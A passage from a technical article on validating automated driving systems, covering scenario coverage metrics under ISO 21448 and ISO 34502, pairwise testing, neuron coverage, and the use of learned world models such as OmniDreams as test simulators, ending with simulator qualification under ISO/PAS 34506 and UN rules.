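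If the car responded with emergency braking instead, and one emergency stop in 10,000 injured somebody in a rear-end collision, the needless stops in the last row would cause about 0.9 injuries, compared with 0.1 missed pedestrians. An early, gentle response is therefore safer as well as more comfortable.

No threshold helps with pedestrians the model has lost track of, because their score is as low as an empty road's. If all copies in the ensemble lose track of the same 26% of hidden pedestrians, the car fails to slow for about 52 of the 200 who step out, even if it slows for all the others.

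A rule based on visible space avoids this dependence on memory. The car treats the edge of the van as a place where somebody could appear, whether or not it has seen anyone, and limits its speed so that it can stop within a chosen distance. With the same reaction time and deceleration as before, the limit is about 33 km/h for a stopping distance of 10 m and 22 km/h for 5 m. On a street with five parked vans per kilometre, driving at the limit for 40 m at each van adds about 4% to the journey time at 33 km/h and 16% at 22 km/h. The rule still needs sensors that detect the van, preferably ones that the world model does not use. At either speed, the car cannot stop in time for somebody who steps out 3 m ahead, so developers need data on how close to moving cars people step out.

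## Arguing that the tests cover enough scenarios

A car that slows for a pedestrian hidden behind a van in one test may not slow when the van is larger, the light is worse or the pedestrian waits longer. Developers cannot test every variant, so they need an argument that the tested scenarios represent the untested ones. They plan the tests and set targets under Clause 9 of ISO 21448, and evaluate the known scenarios under Clause 10.

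The argument usually has five steps. Developers describe the operational design domain (ODD) by attributes such as speed, lighting and road layout, combine the values of these attributes into scenarios, choose a coverage metric and target, run the tests, and justify what they left out. Driving at random is a poor substitute for this process. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out, for example, that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well enough.

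### ISO 34502 and its annexes

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), or ISO 34502, turns these steps into a process for motorways and similar limited-access roads. It starts from risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Combining the risk factors for highway traffic gives 24 basic scenarios, according to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024). Each scenario covers a range of situations, so developers must still choose the speeds and distances to test.

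Annex K covers constrained random testing, a technique common in chip design, as a way to find unknown critical scenarios. *Open-Source Verification with Chisel and Scala* (2021) gives the example of a circuit with a five-bit instruction field that uses only 20 of the 32 possible patterns, so the test generator picks at random from those 20. For a car, the generator could draw speeds, gaps and timings at random while its rules exclude impossible scenes, such as two vehicles in the same place. This can produce combinations that no engineer thought of, but it can only vary parameters that an engineer has listed.

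Annex L addresses whether traffic data are sufficient for setting parameter ranges. If developers have $n$ independent recordings of how long pedestrians stay hidden, the chance that the next pedestrian stays hidden longer than all of them is $1/(n+1)$. With 199 recordings, that is 0.5%, and a test range that ends at the longest recorded time would exclude such a pedestrian. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating the distribution of each parameter from driving data and drawing tests mainly from its dangerous extremes, although the data are scarcest there.

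For a world model, the more serious limit is that the scenario analysis in ISO 34502 explicitly excludes weaknesses of a particular implementation, such as a machine-learning algorithm that misclassifies an object. ISO 34502 leaves those to the system analysis in ISO 21448. This lets different manufacturers, or a regulator, reuse the same catalogue of scenarios. But the catalogue then describes difficult traffic, which may differ from the traffic that a given world model predicts badly.

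### Twelve attributes with five values each

Suppose the developers describe encounters at the parked van by 12 attributes: lighting, weather, road surface, road width, the car's speed, the van's size, oncoming traffic, the number of other people nearby, and the pedestrian's age, walking speed, time in hiding and distance from the car when stepping out. With five values for each attribute, the number of combinations is

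$$5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$$

At one minute per simulated test, running them all would take 464 years.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests. It requires only that every pair of values from two different attributes occur together in at least one test. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,650 value pairs to cover. Each test covers one combination for each pair of attributes, or 66 value pairs in total, so the developers need at least 25 tests.

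Twenty-five tests are enough for up to six attributes with five values each. Twelve such attributes need more, but 45 tests are always enough. Developers can start with the 25 tests for six attributes and, in each test, copy those six values to the other six attributes. They add 20 tests, one for each ordered pair of different values, giving the first value to the first six attributes and the second value to the other six.

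If the car passes all 45 tests, no single value and no pair of values makes it fail every time. A weakness such as "always fails in heavy rain at night" would have shown up. However, the tests contain at most 9,900 of the 27,500 possible combinations of three values (36%), so they can easily miss a failure that requires three conditions.

The result also depends on how the developers list the attributes and their values. In the Zoox case, if "edges out and then stops" is one value of one attribute, a pairwise test set must combine it with speeds above 40 mph. If edging out and stopping are separate attributes, the error requires three values together, and a test set with 100% pairwise coverage may not include that combination.

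Pairwise coverage also does not give a failure rate, because the tests do not represent encounters in the proportions found on the road. Even 45 encounters drawn at random from real traffic, all without a failure, would only rule out a failure rate above 6.4% with 95% confidence, which is far higher than the 0.05% limit in the van example.

Developers can strengthen the method with moderate effort. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes testing combinations of values from two or three of the most influential attributes at a time and adding tests at the boundaries of the ranges. With five values per attribute, covering all combinations for three attributes takes at least 125 tests. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a further step, in which developers sample exact speeds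 and distances within each interval, group similar samples, and test the centre of each group. This reduces the number of tests, but unusual failures are least likely at the centre of a group.

Neither refinement helps with a missing attribute. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) note in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that combinatorial methods depend on experts to choose the parameters.

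### How a figure reaches 100%

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, define several metrics and show how each can mislead. One of them sorts recorded scenarios into categories $C$, such as "cut-in", and labels them with tags $L$, such as "truck". With $N(L,C)$ as the number of scenarios in a category that carry a given tag, coverage is

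$$\text{Coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(L,C)} \min\left(1,\ \frac{N(L,C)}{n}\right)$$

The sum runs over all $K$ pairs of a tag and a category. Coverage reaches 100% when every tag occurs at least $n$ times in every category. Examples of a pair beyond the first $n$ do not raise coverage, so a developer cannot make up for missing cut-ins with more recordings of ordinary lane keeping.

The researchers applied this to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, treating almost 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated vehicle. With 10 categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% for $n = 10$. Another metric, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, was only about 75%. Adding a category for vehicles with no other vehicle ahead would have raised that share to 100% without any new recordings.

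An even easier way is to use only two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", which cover every moment by definition. De Gelder and colleagues give this example as a warning and do not say what level of coverage is sufficient. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a similar criticism of combinatorial testing, that it lacks a systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful.

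### Crossing conditions with 21 behaviours

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* crosses its 21 driving behaviours with six layers of the ODD, because a list of conditions does not specify what the car should do in them. The layers are road geometry, signs and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Eight of the behaviours are for highways, eight for cities and five for depots and similar sites. In a worked example, a vehicle changes lanes on a wet three-lane highway at night while another vehicle cuts in. The pass criteria include a minimum time gap 20% longer than in good conditions, although that percentage is only illustrative.

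This gives each test a purpose that an assessor can check, but it also increases the number of combinations. Adding the 21 behaviours to the 12 attributes of the van example gives about 5.1 billion combinations, and pairwise coverage then needs at least 105 tests.

One team has used the taxonomy to specify rules for a trajectory planner, but its uses for measuring coverage are still untested proposals: scoring how well a set of tests covers the behaviours, labelling fleet recordings by behaviour, and evaluating behaviours in closed-loop traffic. Transitions between behaviours, such as leaving a highway for a city street, have no specification yet.

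The van example shows why these trials matter. The closest listed behaviour to this case is avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, which the taxonomy classifies as mainly a steering task. But when a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the car mainly needs to slow down before anyone is visible. A team that built its tests from the classification might test many ways of steering around people but few ways of approaching a place where someone could appear.

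### The similarity premise

Coverage metrics usually count a cell, meaning one combination of values, as covered after one or a few tests. This assumes that the function behaves similarly throughout the cell. Suppose one value of "time in hiding" stands for three to five seconds, and the world model stops representing a hidden pedestrian after four seconds. A test at 3.5 seconds would pass and the cell would count as covered, although half of the cell is dangerous. A test at the five-second boundary would reveal the problem, but only because the failure begins at a threshold and continues beyond it.

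For many mechanical properties, it is reasonable to assume that a few tests can represent a whole cell of similar scenarios. Braking distance increases smoothly with speed, so tests at 30 and 40 km/h give a good estimate for 35 km/h. A neural network, however, can respond to details that the cell's definition omits, such as a person on the opposite pavement.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) measures how much irrelevant road users affect two models that predict the paths of vehicles. Removing road users whom human annotators had judged irrelevant to the vehicle in question should have left the predictions unchanged, but it changed their errors by an average of 12.7% in one model and 17.0% in the other. Removing relevant road users changed the errors by 62% and 73%, so the models distinguish between the two groups, but not reliably.

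Noise in the recorded positions had much less effect, changing the errors of two other models by only about 1% to 2%. The premise may therefore hold for small shifts in position but fail when a bystander appears or disappears, a difference that few attribute lists include. *ControlledShifts* (2026) turns the removal of irrelevant road users into a benchmark and reserves the most crowded 15% of scenes for testing.

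A changed prediction does not always change the plan. *CADET* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) examined SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images, by deleting one detected road user at a time from 81 recorded frames. Deleting a road user who could affect the car shifted the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as deleting an irrelevant one. But deleting the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame shifted the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant one.

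This comparison somewhat overstates the problem. Each frame contains about 50 road users, and the largest of many small effects will look large compared with an average. The study also uses a geometric rule for relevance, which counts a parked van outside the car's lane as irrelevant even if it hides a pedestrian. Some of the influence classified as spurious could therefore be justified caution.

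Larger jumps occur when the images themselves change. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) also disturbed the camera images given to Alpamayo R1. When the model's written explanation changed, its planned path moved by 21.8 m, 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. Developers could therefore use a changed explanation as a sign that the model responds differently to two scenes in the same cell.

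*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that small camera disturbances often caused abrupt steering in an end-to-end network, while a modular system using lidar degraded more gradually. The two systems differed in both sensor and design, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

These results do not refute the premise for every attribute, but they mean that developers have to test it. They can run several tests at random points in a cell. If the function fails in a share $q$ of the cell, the chance that $m$ tests find at least one failure is

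$$1-(1-q)^m$$

Ten tests in a cell have a 94% chance of finding a failure that affects a quarter of the cell, but only a 10% chance of finding one that affects 1% of it. Running ten tests per cell would increase the 45 pairwise tests to 450, and passing them all would still not rule out small dangerous regions.

### Four things a test programme can cover

Developers most often measure coverage of traffic scenarios, but they can also measure coverage of the training data, the model's internal states, or the actions a planner may query the model about. Tests can reach 100% coverage on any of these measures and still miss something in the van example.

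| Coverage of | What the metric counts | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Combinations of attribute values with at least one test | A pedestrian who waits longer than any value on the list |
| Training data | Combinations with enough recordings | A model that has the recordings but has not learned from them |
| Internal states | Patterns of activity in the network during the tests | A forgotten pedestrian, if the state matches that of an empty road |
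| Actions | Combinations of scene and action with a known outcome | A late swerve through a narrower gap than any tested |

#### Scenarios

There is limited evidence that higher scenario coverage finds more failures. The survey of generative AI reports that one combinatorial algorithm greatly reduced the number of tests while still detecting faults. The highD experiment measured recordings and did not test a driving system. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), an interview study with engineers, describes the coverage and completeness of critical scenarios as "unknown and questionable".

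The figure can also count tests that never took place as planned. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, requested 360 test drives from a simulator that generates its scenes. Only 304 fully matched the request, while 56 matched it in part. Their metric counts a requested condition as covered only if it occurred in a plausible run that does not duplicate another:

$$C_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{valid}} \cap \Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}$$

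Here $\Omega_{\text{req}}$ is the set of requested conditions and $\Omega_{\text{valid}}$ is the set that valid runs contain. Under the proposed stopping rule, testing may end when recent runs add little coverage and reveal few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and no required condition is missing. This rule is better than a fixed number of runs, but new failures will also stop appearing if the generator keeps producing similar scenes.

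#### Training data

Developers can apply the same tags to training data and count recordings instead of tests. This is a good way to find gaps, such as the shortage of pedestrian collisions in Qu and colleagues' CARLA data or the single set of friction conditions in Khan and Šiljak's data.

The gaps in real recordings tend to involve hazardous driving, because people mostly drive safely. *ReSim* (2025) therefore adds hazardous driving from a simulator. *RISE* (2026) uses a dataset of alternative driving actions, which does not yet cover every training scene because generating and filtering the examples is resource-intensive.

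An empty cell in the table of training recordings is evidence that the model has not learned that scenario. A full table is weaker evidence that the model has learned every scenario, because rare scenes barely affect the training loss, so a model can receive the right recordings and learn little from them.

#### Internal states

Metrics for internal states are based on code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. The first, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons whose activity exceeds a set level at least once during testing. Later metrics divide each neuron's range of activity into sections or measure how much the network's activity on a test differs from its activity on the training data.

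*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading recent metric, NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 would lower the variance to 62.5, so coverage would fall even though the developers had tested more. To avoid this, NLC ignores tests that do not raise its value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

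Evidence is mixed on whether coverage metrics predict failures. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites an experiment with a simple driving game in which high neuron coverage did not coincide with high rewards. However, Kim and colleagues report that input domain coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. This method compresses each input into a few learned features and counts the combinations of these features in the tests. A world model already has an encoder, so developers could try the same with its internal state. For now, these metrics are more useful for generating varied tests than for arguing that testing is complete, because developers cannot tell from a gap in unnamed features how often the car will encounter the missing combinations.

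#### Actions

Coverage of actions matters most when the model is used for planning, because the planner queries it about manoeuvres that drivers rarely perform. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states that a model can learn the average effect of each action only if the recorded data include every action the planner may query, in every state. Within each state, the choice of action must also be unrelated to other factors that affect the outcome. Driving data violate this second condition when people brake hard because of a danger that the model's input does not show.

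Common benchmarks provide little evidence that the tests cover enough scenarios. According to *VehDyn* (2026), benchmarks for driving world models draw their scenes from real recordings or internet videos. *BirdDreams* (2026) likewise uses the recorded path as the action in its main comparisons, and examines separately what happens when the car departs from it. Averages can also hide weaknesses. *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, found that some models followed movement commands almost perfectly but barely responded to turning commands. A driving model with a similar weakness could predict the results of braking accurately but be useless for predicting the results of swerving.

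Action coverage can look better than it is if a planner favors plans that developers haven't checked. Suppose a planner compares 90 braking plans and 10 swerves in every scene, and developers have checked the outcomes of only the braking plans. They have covered 90% of the plans the planner compares. If it picks a swerve in 40% of scenes, they have covered only 60% of the plans it carries out.

Developers might want to fill the gap by using the world model to predict what would have happened in a recorded scene if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator, which can rerun the same scene with a different action. In one scene, a red car emerges from a side street whatever the automated car does. Given the recording up to that point and the new action, the world model generated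 a future without the red car. Across the benchmark, two models of different types failed to match the reruns.

This shows that the models' answers cannot replace missing outcomes, so developers need to carry out the untested actions on a test track or in an independent simulator. It is not evidence that the models plan badly, because they had no information that the red car was coming.

### When a coverage figure supports a safety claim

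A coverage figure supports a safety claim only if a gap in coverage would correspond to a gap in safety. Otherwise, "100% pairwise coverage" shows only that 45 tests were run. The attributes therefore have to include the triggering conditions from Clause 7, and repeated tests have to show that the cells are reasonably uniform. The developers should also fix the attributes and the target before they see the results, because merging cells can raise the figure without any further testing.

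The figure should also count encounters instead of cells. A dry street in daylight may be one cell among thousands but account for half of all driving. Weighting by frequency makes it possible to compare what the developers left out with the acceptable risk. If untested cells account for a share $u$ of encounters and the car fails in a share $p$ of the rest, the overall failure rate is at most

$$u + (1-u)\,p$$

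because the car might fail in every untested encounter. With a limit of one failure in 2,000, the untested cells may therefore account for no more than 0.05% of encounters, even if the car never fails anywhere else. A developer who covers 99% of encounters has left out 20 times too many.

Some omissions need no such allowance, such as combinations that cannot occur (a snow-covered road at 30 °C, for example). For the rest, developers can test more, show by other means that failures in those conditions are rare, or exclude the conditions from the ODD if the car can recognise them in advance.

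## Using a learned world model as the test environment

Developers can use a world model as a simulator to test a driving system in encounters that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, which leaves a smaller share of encounters untested. But errors in the world model can make the driving system look safer than it is.

### How a generated test drive works

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one such simulator. A test starts with a camera image, a text description of the weather and lighting, and a schematic map with lane lines, traffic lights and a box for each road user. The driving system receives the image and plans a path. A separate program, AlpaSim, moves the car along this path and updates the map. OmniDreams turns the map into the next camera images, using its memory of earlier ones, and the driving system plans again.

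OmniDreams therefore supplies only what the cameras would record. AlpaSim calculates how the car moves, and the other road users follow recorded paths or a separate traffic model. This helps with the pedestrian behind the van, because AlpaSim stores the pedestrian's path while the van blocks the view. But a pedestrian on a recorded path does not react to the car, so they will step out even if the car comes faster and a real person would hesitate.

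The four-camera version generates video in blocks of 16 images, or about half a second, and AlpaSim fixes everyone's movements for each block in advance. If a pedestrian appears just after a block begins, the car cannot respond until the next one, and at 40 km/h it travels up to 5.9 m before then. A car that replans ten times a second would respond sooner, so the simulator could produce a collision that would not happen on the road.

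Other developers use similar loops. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to produce camera images and lidar scans. Engineers can change the car's path, rearrange the road and other road users, or set the weather with a text description. Wayve's GAIA-3 can replay a recorded drive with a different path for the car while keeping the rest of the scene consistent, according to *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026). Xiaomi feeds generated images to its driving software, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows seven-camera videos lasting 45 seconds.

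*HelloWorld* (2026) points out that once the car leaves the recorded path, the driving system makes decisions from generated images and the simulator builds on its own earlier output. No recording can then show whether either of them is still right.

### Familiar ingredients and unfamiliar events

Whether a learned simulator can reveal unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3 in SOTIF) depends on what is new about them. Often only the combination of elements is new, as when the training data contains vans, heavy rain and running children, but no child who runs out from behind a van in heavy rain. The simulator has a reasonable basis for generating this scene, and the test can uncover an area 3 scenario if nobody knew the combination was dangerous for the car. The basis is weaker when the elements affect each other. If the training data contains rain and hard braking only separately, the simulator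 may generate a wet road on which cars stop as if it were dry.

Waymo's examples of events that its fleet has never encountered include a tornado and an elephant. However, Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, which probably included elephants. The lidar scan of the elephant is harder to trust, because Waymo trained the model to convert its knowledge of video into lidar data but has no scan of a real elephant on the road to compare with the result.

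NVIDIA also had trouble with unusual objects. When its engineers inserted one into the first image, the schematic map had no matching box, and this conflict often caused visual errors and inconsistent motion. They trained another version of OmniDreams with some of the boxes randomly removed, so that it learned to continue an object's movement from the images alone. This produces believable motion, but if a van hides the object, only the network's memory preserves it, without the protection that AlpaSim gives an ordinary pedestrian.

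The simulator is unlikely to produce an event that is missing from the data and that no engineer thinks to request. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generative driving models often perform much worse when conditions differ from those in training, and calls for tests in new cities, with other sensors and with rare interactions.

A simulated failure is useful even when the simulator is imperfect, because developers can repeat the scenario on a test track and discard false alarms. If 10 of 50 simulated failures turn out to be real, the developers have wasted 40 checks but found 10 hazards. A simulated pass doesn't prompt them to check again. Developers therefore need much stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate when they use it to declare a scenario safe than when they use it to search for hazards.

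### A robot among obstacles in Unity

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the October 2026 paper that labels simulated violations as area 3 finds, illustrates this difference. Although it refers to SOTIF, it tests a robot's navigation software rather than a car. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting stationary obstacles. The room runs in Unity, where programmers specify how objects move, so the simulator is not learned. The learned parts are the robot's driving policy and the two language models that write and criticise the layouts.

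The experiment compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each layout 50 times. The robot collided more often and succeeded less often in the language models' layouts. In one of the worst, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it had 89 collisions and ran out of time in 15 of the 50 runs. The random layouts covered the room more evenly, so the two methods complement each other. Some of the language models' layouts contained more than the permitted ten obstacles, so a failure in one of those may be outside the domain the robot was designed for.

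The framework assigns any layout that leads to a violation to area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, without checking whether the engineers already knew about the problem. More seriously, its formula assigns a layout without a violation to area 1, the known safe scenarios. Fifty runs without a failure only rule out a failure rate above 5.8% with 95% confidence, even if the simulation is perfect. The experiment is evidence that language models can search for difficult layouts, but not that a learned simulator would show the consequences correctly.

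### Comparison with real drives

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for learned simulators, drawing partly on SOTIF. Realistic video is the lowest level and supports no safety claim. At the second level, the simulated world has to respond to the car's actions. At the third, the developers declare the conditions and length of time for which these responses are valid, and the simulator has to reject tests outside those limits. At the fourth, developers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the driving system. A pass counts as evidence of safety only at the fifth level, where simulation results correlate with results on the road.

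The most direct way to check the simulator is to repeat a real drive in it. Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, argues for comparing identical scenarios one by one. Matching overall statistics, such as how often vehicles brake hard, can hide errors that cancel each other out.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks of this kind. In the first, the simulated car followed the path a human driver had taken and completed all 90 recorded events. In the second, a driving system planned from original camera images and from the simulator's versions of them. The end points of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 m, and its decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of the images.

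These results are good, but they give only limited support to a safety argument. Replaying a successful human drive can reveal a simulator that causes false failures, but not one that lets a dangerous drive succeed. Disagreement on 1% of images is also large compared with the limit of one failure in 2,000 encounters in the van example. Many of those disagreements may be harmless, for instance if the car decides to stop one image later, so developers would need to examine them individually.

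The tests start 1.2 seconds before each event. This gives simulation errors less time to build up, but a pedestrian who walks behind a van four seconds before stepping out is already hidden when the test starts. Unless the driving system also receives the earlier real images, it has no memory of the pedestrian.

A mismatch with a real drive is not always an error. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model should not be penalized for failing to reproduce the recorded future when several safe ones were possible. For example, a pedestrian who waited in the real drive may step out in the simulation. Developers can compare how often pedestrians step out across many similar real and simulated encounters, and they should report rare encounters separately.

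### Actions that nobody recorded

A driving system under test may brake or swerve where the human driver carried on, so the world model must be able to follow commands that differ from what the human did. Oefinger and colleagues measured how well two open driving world models, Vista and Epona, do this. They gave each model 400 commands covering eight kinds of manoeuvre, then used another network to estimate the car's motion from the generated video.

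| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the statistics of generated and real video. Vista scores slightly better on FVD than the other model but follows commands much worse. This shows that realistic video does not guarantee a correct response, though two models are too few to show how common such a reversal is.

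Both models did better than the 12.5% expected by chance for eight manoeuvres, but they were poor at starting and stopping, and stopping matters most at the van. A stop from 40 km/h takes about 2.15 seconds, which is longer than Vista keeps the car within half a lane's width of its commanded path. Epona keeps the car within that distance for 3.2 seconds, long enough for the stop but not for the 7.2-second approach at 20 km/h.

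The measurement has its own error because the estimating network is off by 0.77 m on average, even for real videos. The measurement also compares the video only with the command, so it cannot show whether a real car could have carried out that command. For example, a video of a car stopping instantly on ice would score perfectly if the command was to stop instantly.

OmniDreams avoids part of this problem because AlpaSim calculates the car's motion and redraws the map from its new position. NVIDIA also compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in three dimensions. Near the recorded path, the two produced similarly realistic video. Farther from it, NuRec's video became much less realistic, while the realism of OmniDreams' video changed little. But the comparison again used FVD, which compares the video with ordinary recordings, so a realistic video of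 an empty road would score well even if it left out a person who should be there.

Developers can test this by changing one thing and checking whether the rest of the scene responds as it should. In the scene from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the red car should emerge from the side street whether or not the automated car brakes. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) includes such counterfactual tests, as well as tests that intervene partway through a rollout. For a command that no recording contains, developers need a reference from a test track or a simulator with programmed physics.

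### Physical consistency over time

Generated scenes can also become less consistent as a test goes on. NVIDIA divided 20-second OmniDreams videos into four parts and compared each with real footage. The FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. An earlier training method had been worse, with a rise from 109.3 to 409.2. (These values are not comparable with those for Vista and Epona, because FVD depends on the number of videos and other details of the test.)

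Using a faster component to turn the model's internal representation into images also reduced video quality. The FVD rose from 24.8 to 45.4, a standard vehicle detector's score on the generated images fell from 0.400 to 0.376, and a measure of whether the geometry of successive images agrees worsened slightly. These scores are useful warnings, but none of them would reveal that one pedestrian had vanished from an otherwise excellent video.

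Human judges can notice problems that a formula misses. For *WAM-Sim0.1*, 15 experts rated videos of 60 driving scenarios on a five-point scale for physical realism, among other qualities. But people are poor at judging by eye whether a car that stopped in 13 m should have needed 17 m.

A more informative test would check the property that the safety claim depends on. In the van example, developers could hide the pedestrian for 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then check that exactly one person reappears, from a position that the person could have reached. They could repeat this while the car brakes, creeps forward or waits. If the model loses track of the pedestrian after eight seconds, developers should not count a test that hides the pedestrian for longer as a pass.

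### Agreement on which system fails

A simulator with visible errors would still be useful if the systems that were dangerous in it were also the ones that were dangerous on the road. NVIDIA tested four driving systems on 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec. The systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by their combined rate of collisions and road departures.

Agreement with NuRec is weaker evidence that OmniDreams can faithfully stand in for the real world than NVIDIA suggests, because NuRec is itself a simulator, although one that stays close to real recordings. The comparison counted incidents only while the car was within 4 m of the recorded path, where NuRec is most reliable. Three of the four systems were the same software, Alpamayo 1.5, with four cameras, two cameras and one camera, so any reasonable simulator should rank those three correctly. Two simulators that ranked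 four systems at random would produce the same ranking one time in 24 on average.

Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, according to Wayve, early studies with GAIA-3 found simulated results close to those from real driving, and the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell to a fifth. Rejecting fewer tests makes the simulator more efficient, but it does not show that the accepted tests give correct results.

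A correct ranking is enough for choosing the better of two software versions, but not for deciding whether either is safe. A safety argument also requires the simulator to match reality in individual encounters. Suppose a car fails in 10 of 10,000 real encounters, and the simulator predicts 10 failures in different encounters. The failure rates match, but developers who fix the 10 simulated failures will leave all the real ones in place.

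The best available test is to replay real failures in the simulator and count how many recur. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator reproduces at least 90% of such failures, developers would need to replay 29 independent ones and have all of them recur. The recall behind the Zoox example involved one collision. Developers can add near misses and failures from test tracks, but Oefinger and colleagues say suitable real failure data is scarce. If a failure does not recur, engineers have to determine whether the simulator failed to reproduce the hazard or the driving system happened to respond better the second time.

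### Shared blind spots

As the van example showed, a simulator's omissions do most harm in the encounters that the driving system handles worst. Let $f$ be the share of real encounters in which the system fails, and $m$ the share in which the simulator leaves out the hazard. If the simulator makes no other errors, the failure rate it shows lies between two limits:

$$\max(0,\ f-m) \;\le\; f_{\text{sim}} \;\le\; f$$

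Suppose the system fails in 0.1% of its encounters with a hazard. A simulator that omits the hazard from 1% of encounters can hide every failure if that 1% includes all the encounters in which the system would fail.

Training the driving system and the simulator on the same data makes them more likely to share the same gaps. If the recordings contain hardly any pedestrians who wait longer than four seconds, the driving system may not learn to expect them and the simulator may not learn to generate them. The result would be a common-mode failure, as when a rule-based check relies on the network it is checking.

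Some current designs link the simulator to the driving model. *GAIA-2* (2025), Wayve's paper on the predecessor of GAIA-3, explains that the simulator can take internal representations from a proprietary driving model as input. These representations are a convenient way for developers to describe a scene, but they may omit details that the driving model ignores.

NVIDIA also turned OmniDreams into a driving system. In tests on 574 NuRec scenes, this system collided in 4.2% of cases, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, which has about five times as many parameters. It ranked first in both NuRec and OmniDreams, so the ranking gives no sign that OmniDreams is biased towards a system built from it. But the ranking might not reveal a blind spot that the simulator shares with the systems it tests, because the simulator could miss the same few failures in every system trained on similar data.

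Different starting values do not remove the problem, as Khan and Šiljak's ensemble showed on the slippery floor, and a different design may not remove it either. Separate recordings help more, particularly if they come from other cities and other types of vehicle. But two companies' datasets can still share a gap, because both consist mostly of uneventful driving.

Developers can measure how often the driving system and the simulator fail on the same events by testing both on real events that neither model has seen. Suppose that, out of 2,000 difficult events, the driving system fails in 100 and the simulator gets 100 wrong. If the errors were unrelated, about five events would appear in both groups. Finding 40 would be strong evidence of a common weakness. The developers should then test that kind of event on a track or in a simulator with programmed physics, because more runs in the learned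 simulator would repeat the same error.

### ISO/PAS 34506 and the UN rules

When Oefinger and colleagues published their proposal in July 2026, they found no established procedure for qualifying a generative world model as a simulator. ISO has since published a general method for qualifying simulators, *Qualification of virtual test environments* (ISO/PAS 34506, 2026). In November, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that it was the first international standard of its kind. Experts from the University of Warwick's WMG and Transport Canada led the work.

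The standard provides for qualifying a simulator at three levels: its performance, the process used to develop it, and the way testers use it. Good performance in one set of tests is therefore not enough. The published description does not set out separate criteria for learned simulators, so the table is an interpretation of what their developers would have to show at each level, not a summary of the standard's requirements.

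| Level | Typical evidence for a simulator with programmed physics | Additional evidence for a learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Measured errors of the vehicle and sensor models | Correct responses to unrecorded actions, and real failures that recur in simulation |
| Development process | Reviewed code and controlled versions | The origin of the training data, its overlap with the driving system's data, and new tests after retraining |
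| Usage | The roads, vehicles and weather that the simulator represents | Limits on manoeuvres and test length, and a way to reject unfamiliar scenes |

ISO/PAS 34506 can support an application for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, part of a new set of UN rules for automated driving, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the rules require credible test methods, including simulation, test tracks and real-world driving. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments are fit for purpose, according to Highways News.

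An amendment proposed in June 2026 and summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) would add a more specific duty to the parallel global technical regulation. Under a new paragraph, 5.2.1.8.1, manufacturers would have to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the set of programs that produce a simulated test, such as OmniDreams, AlpaSim and the traffic model. The duty would cover learned components because the wording makes no exception for them, but the summary contains no test designed for them.

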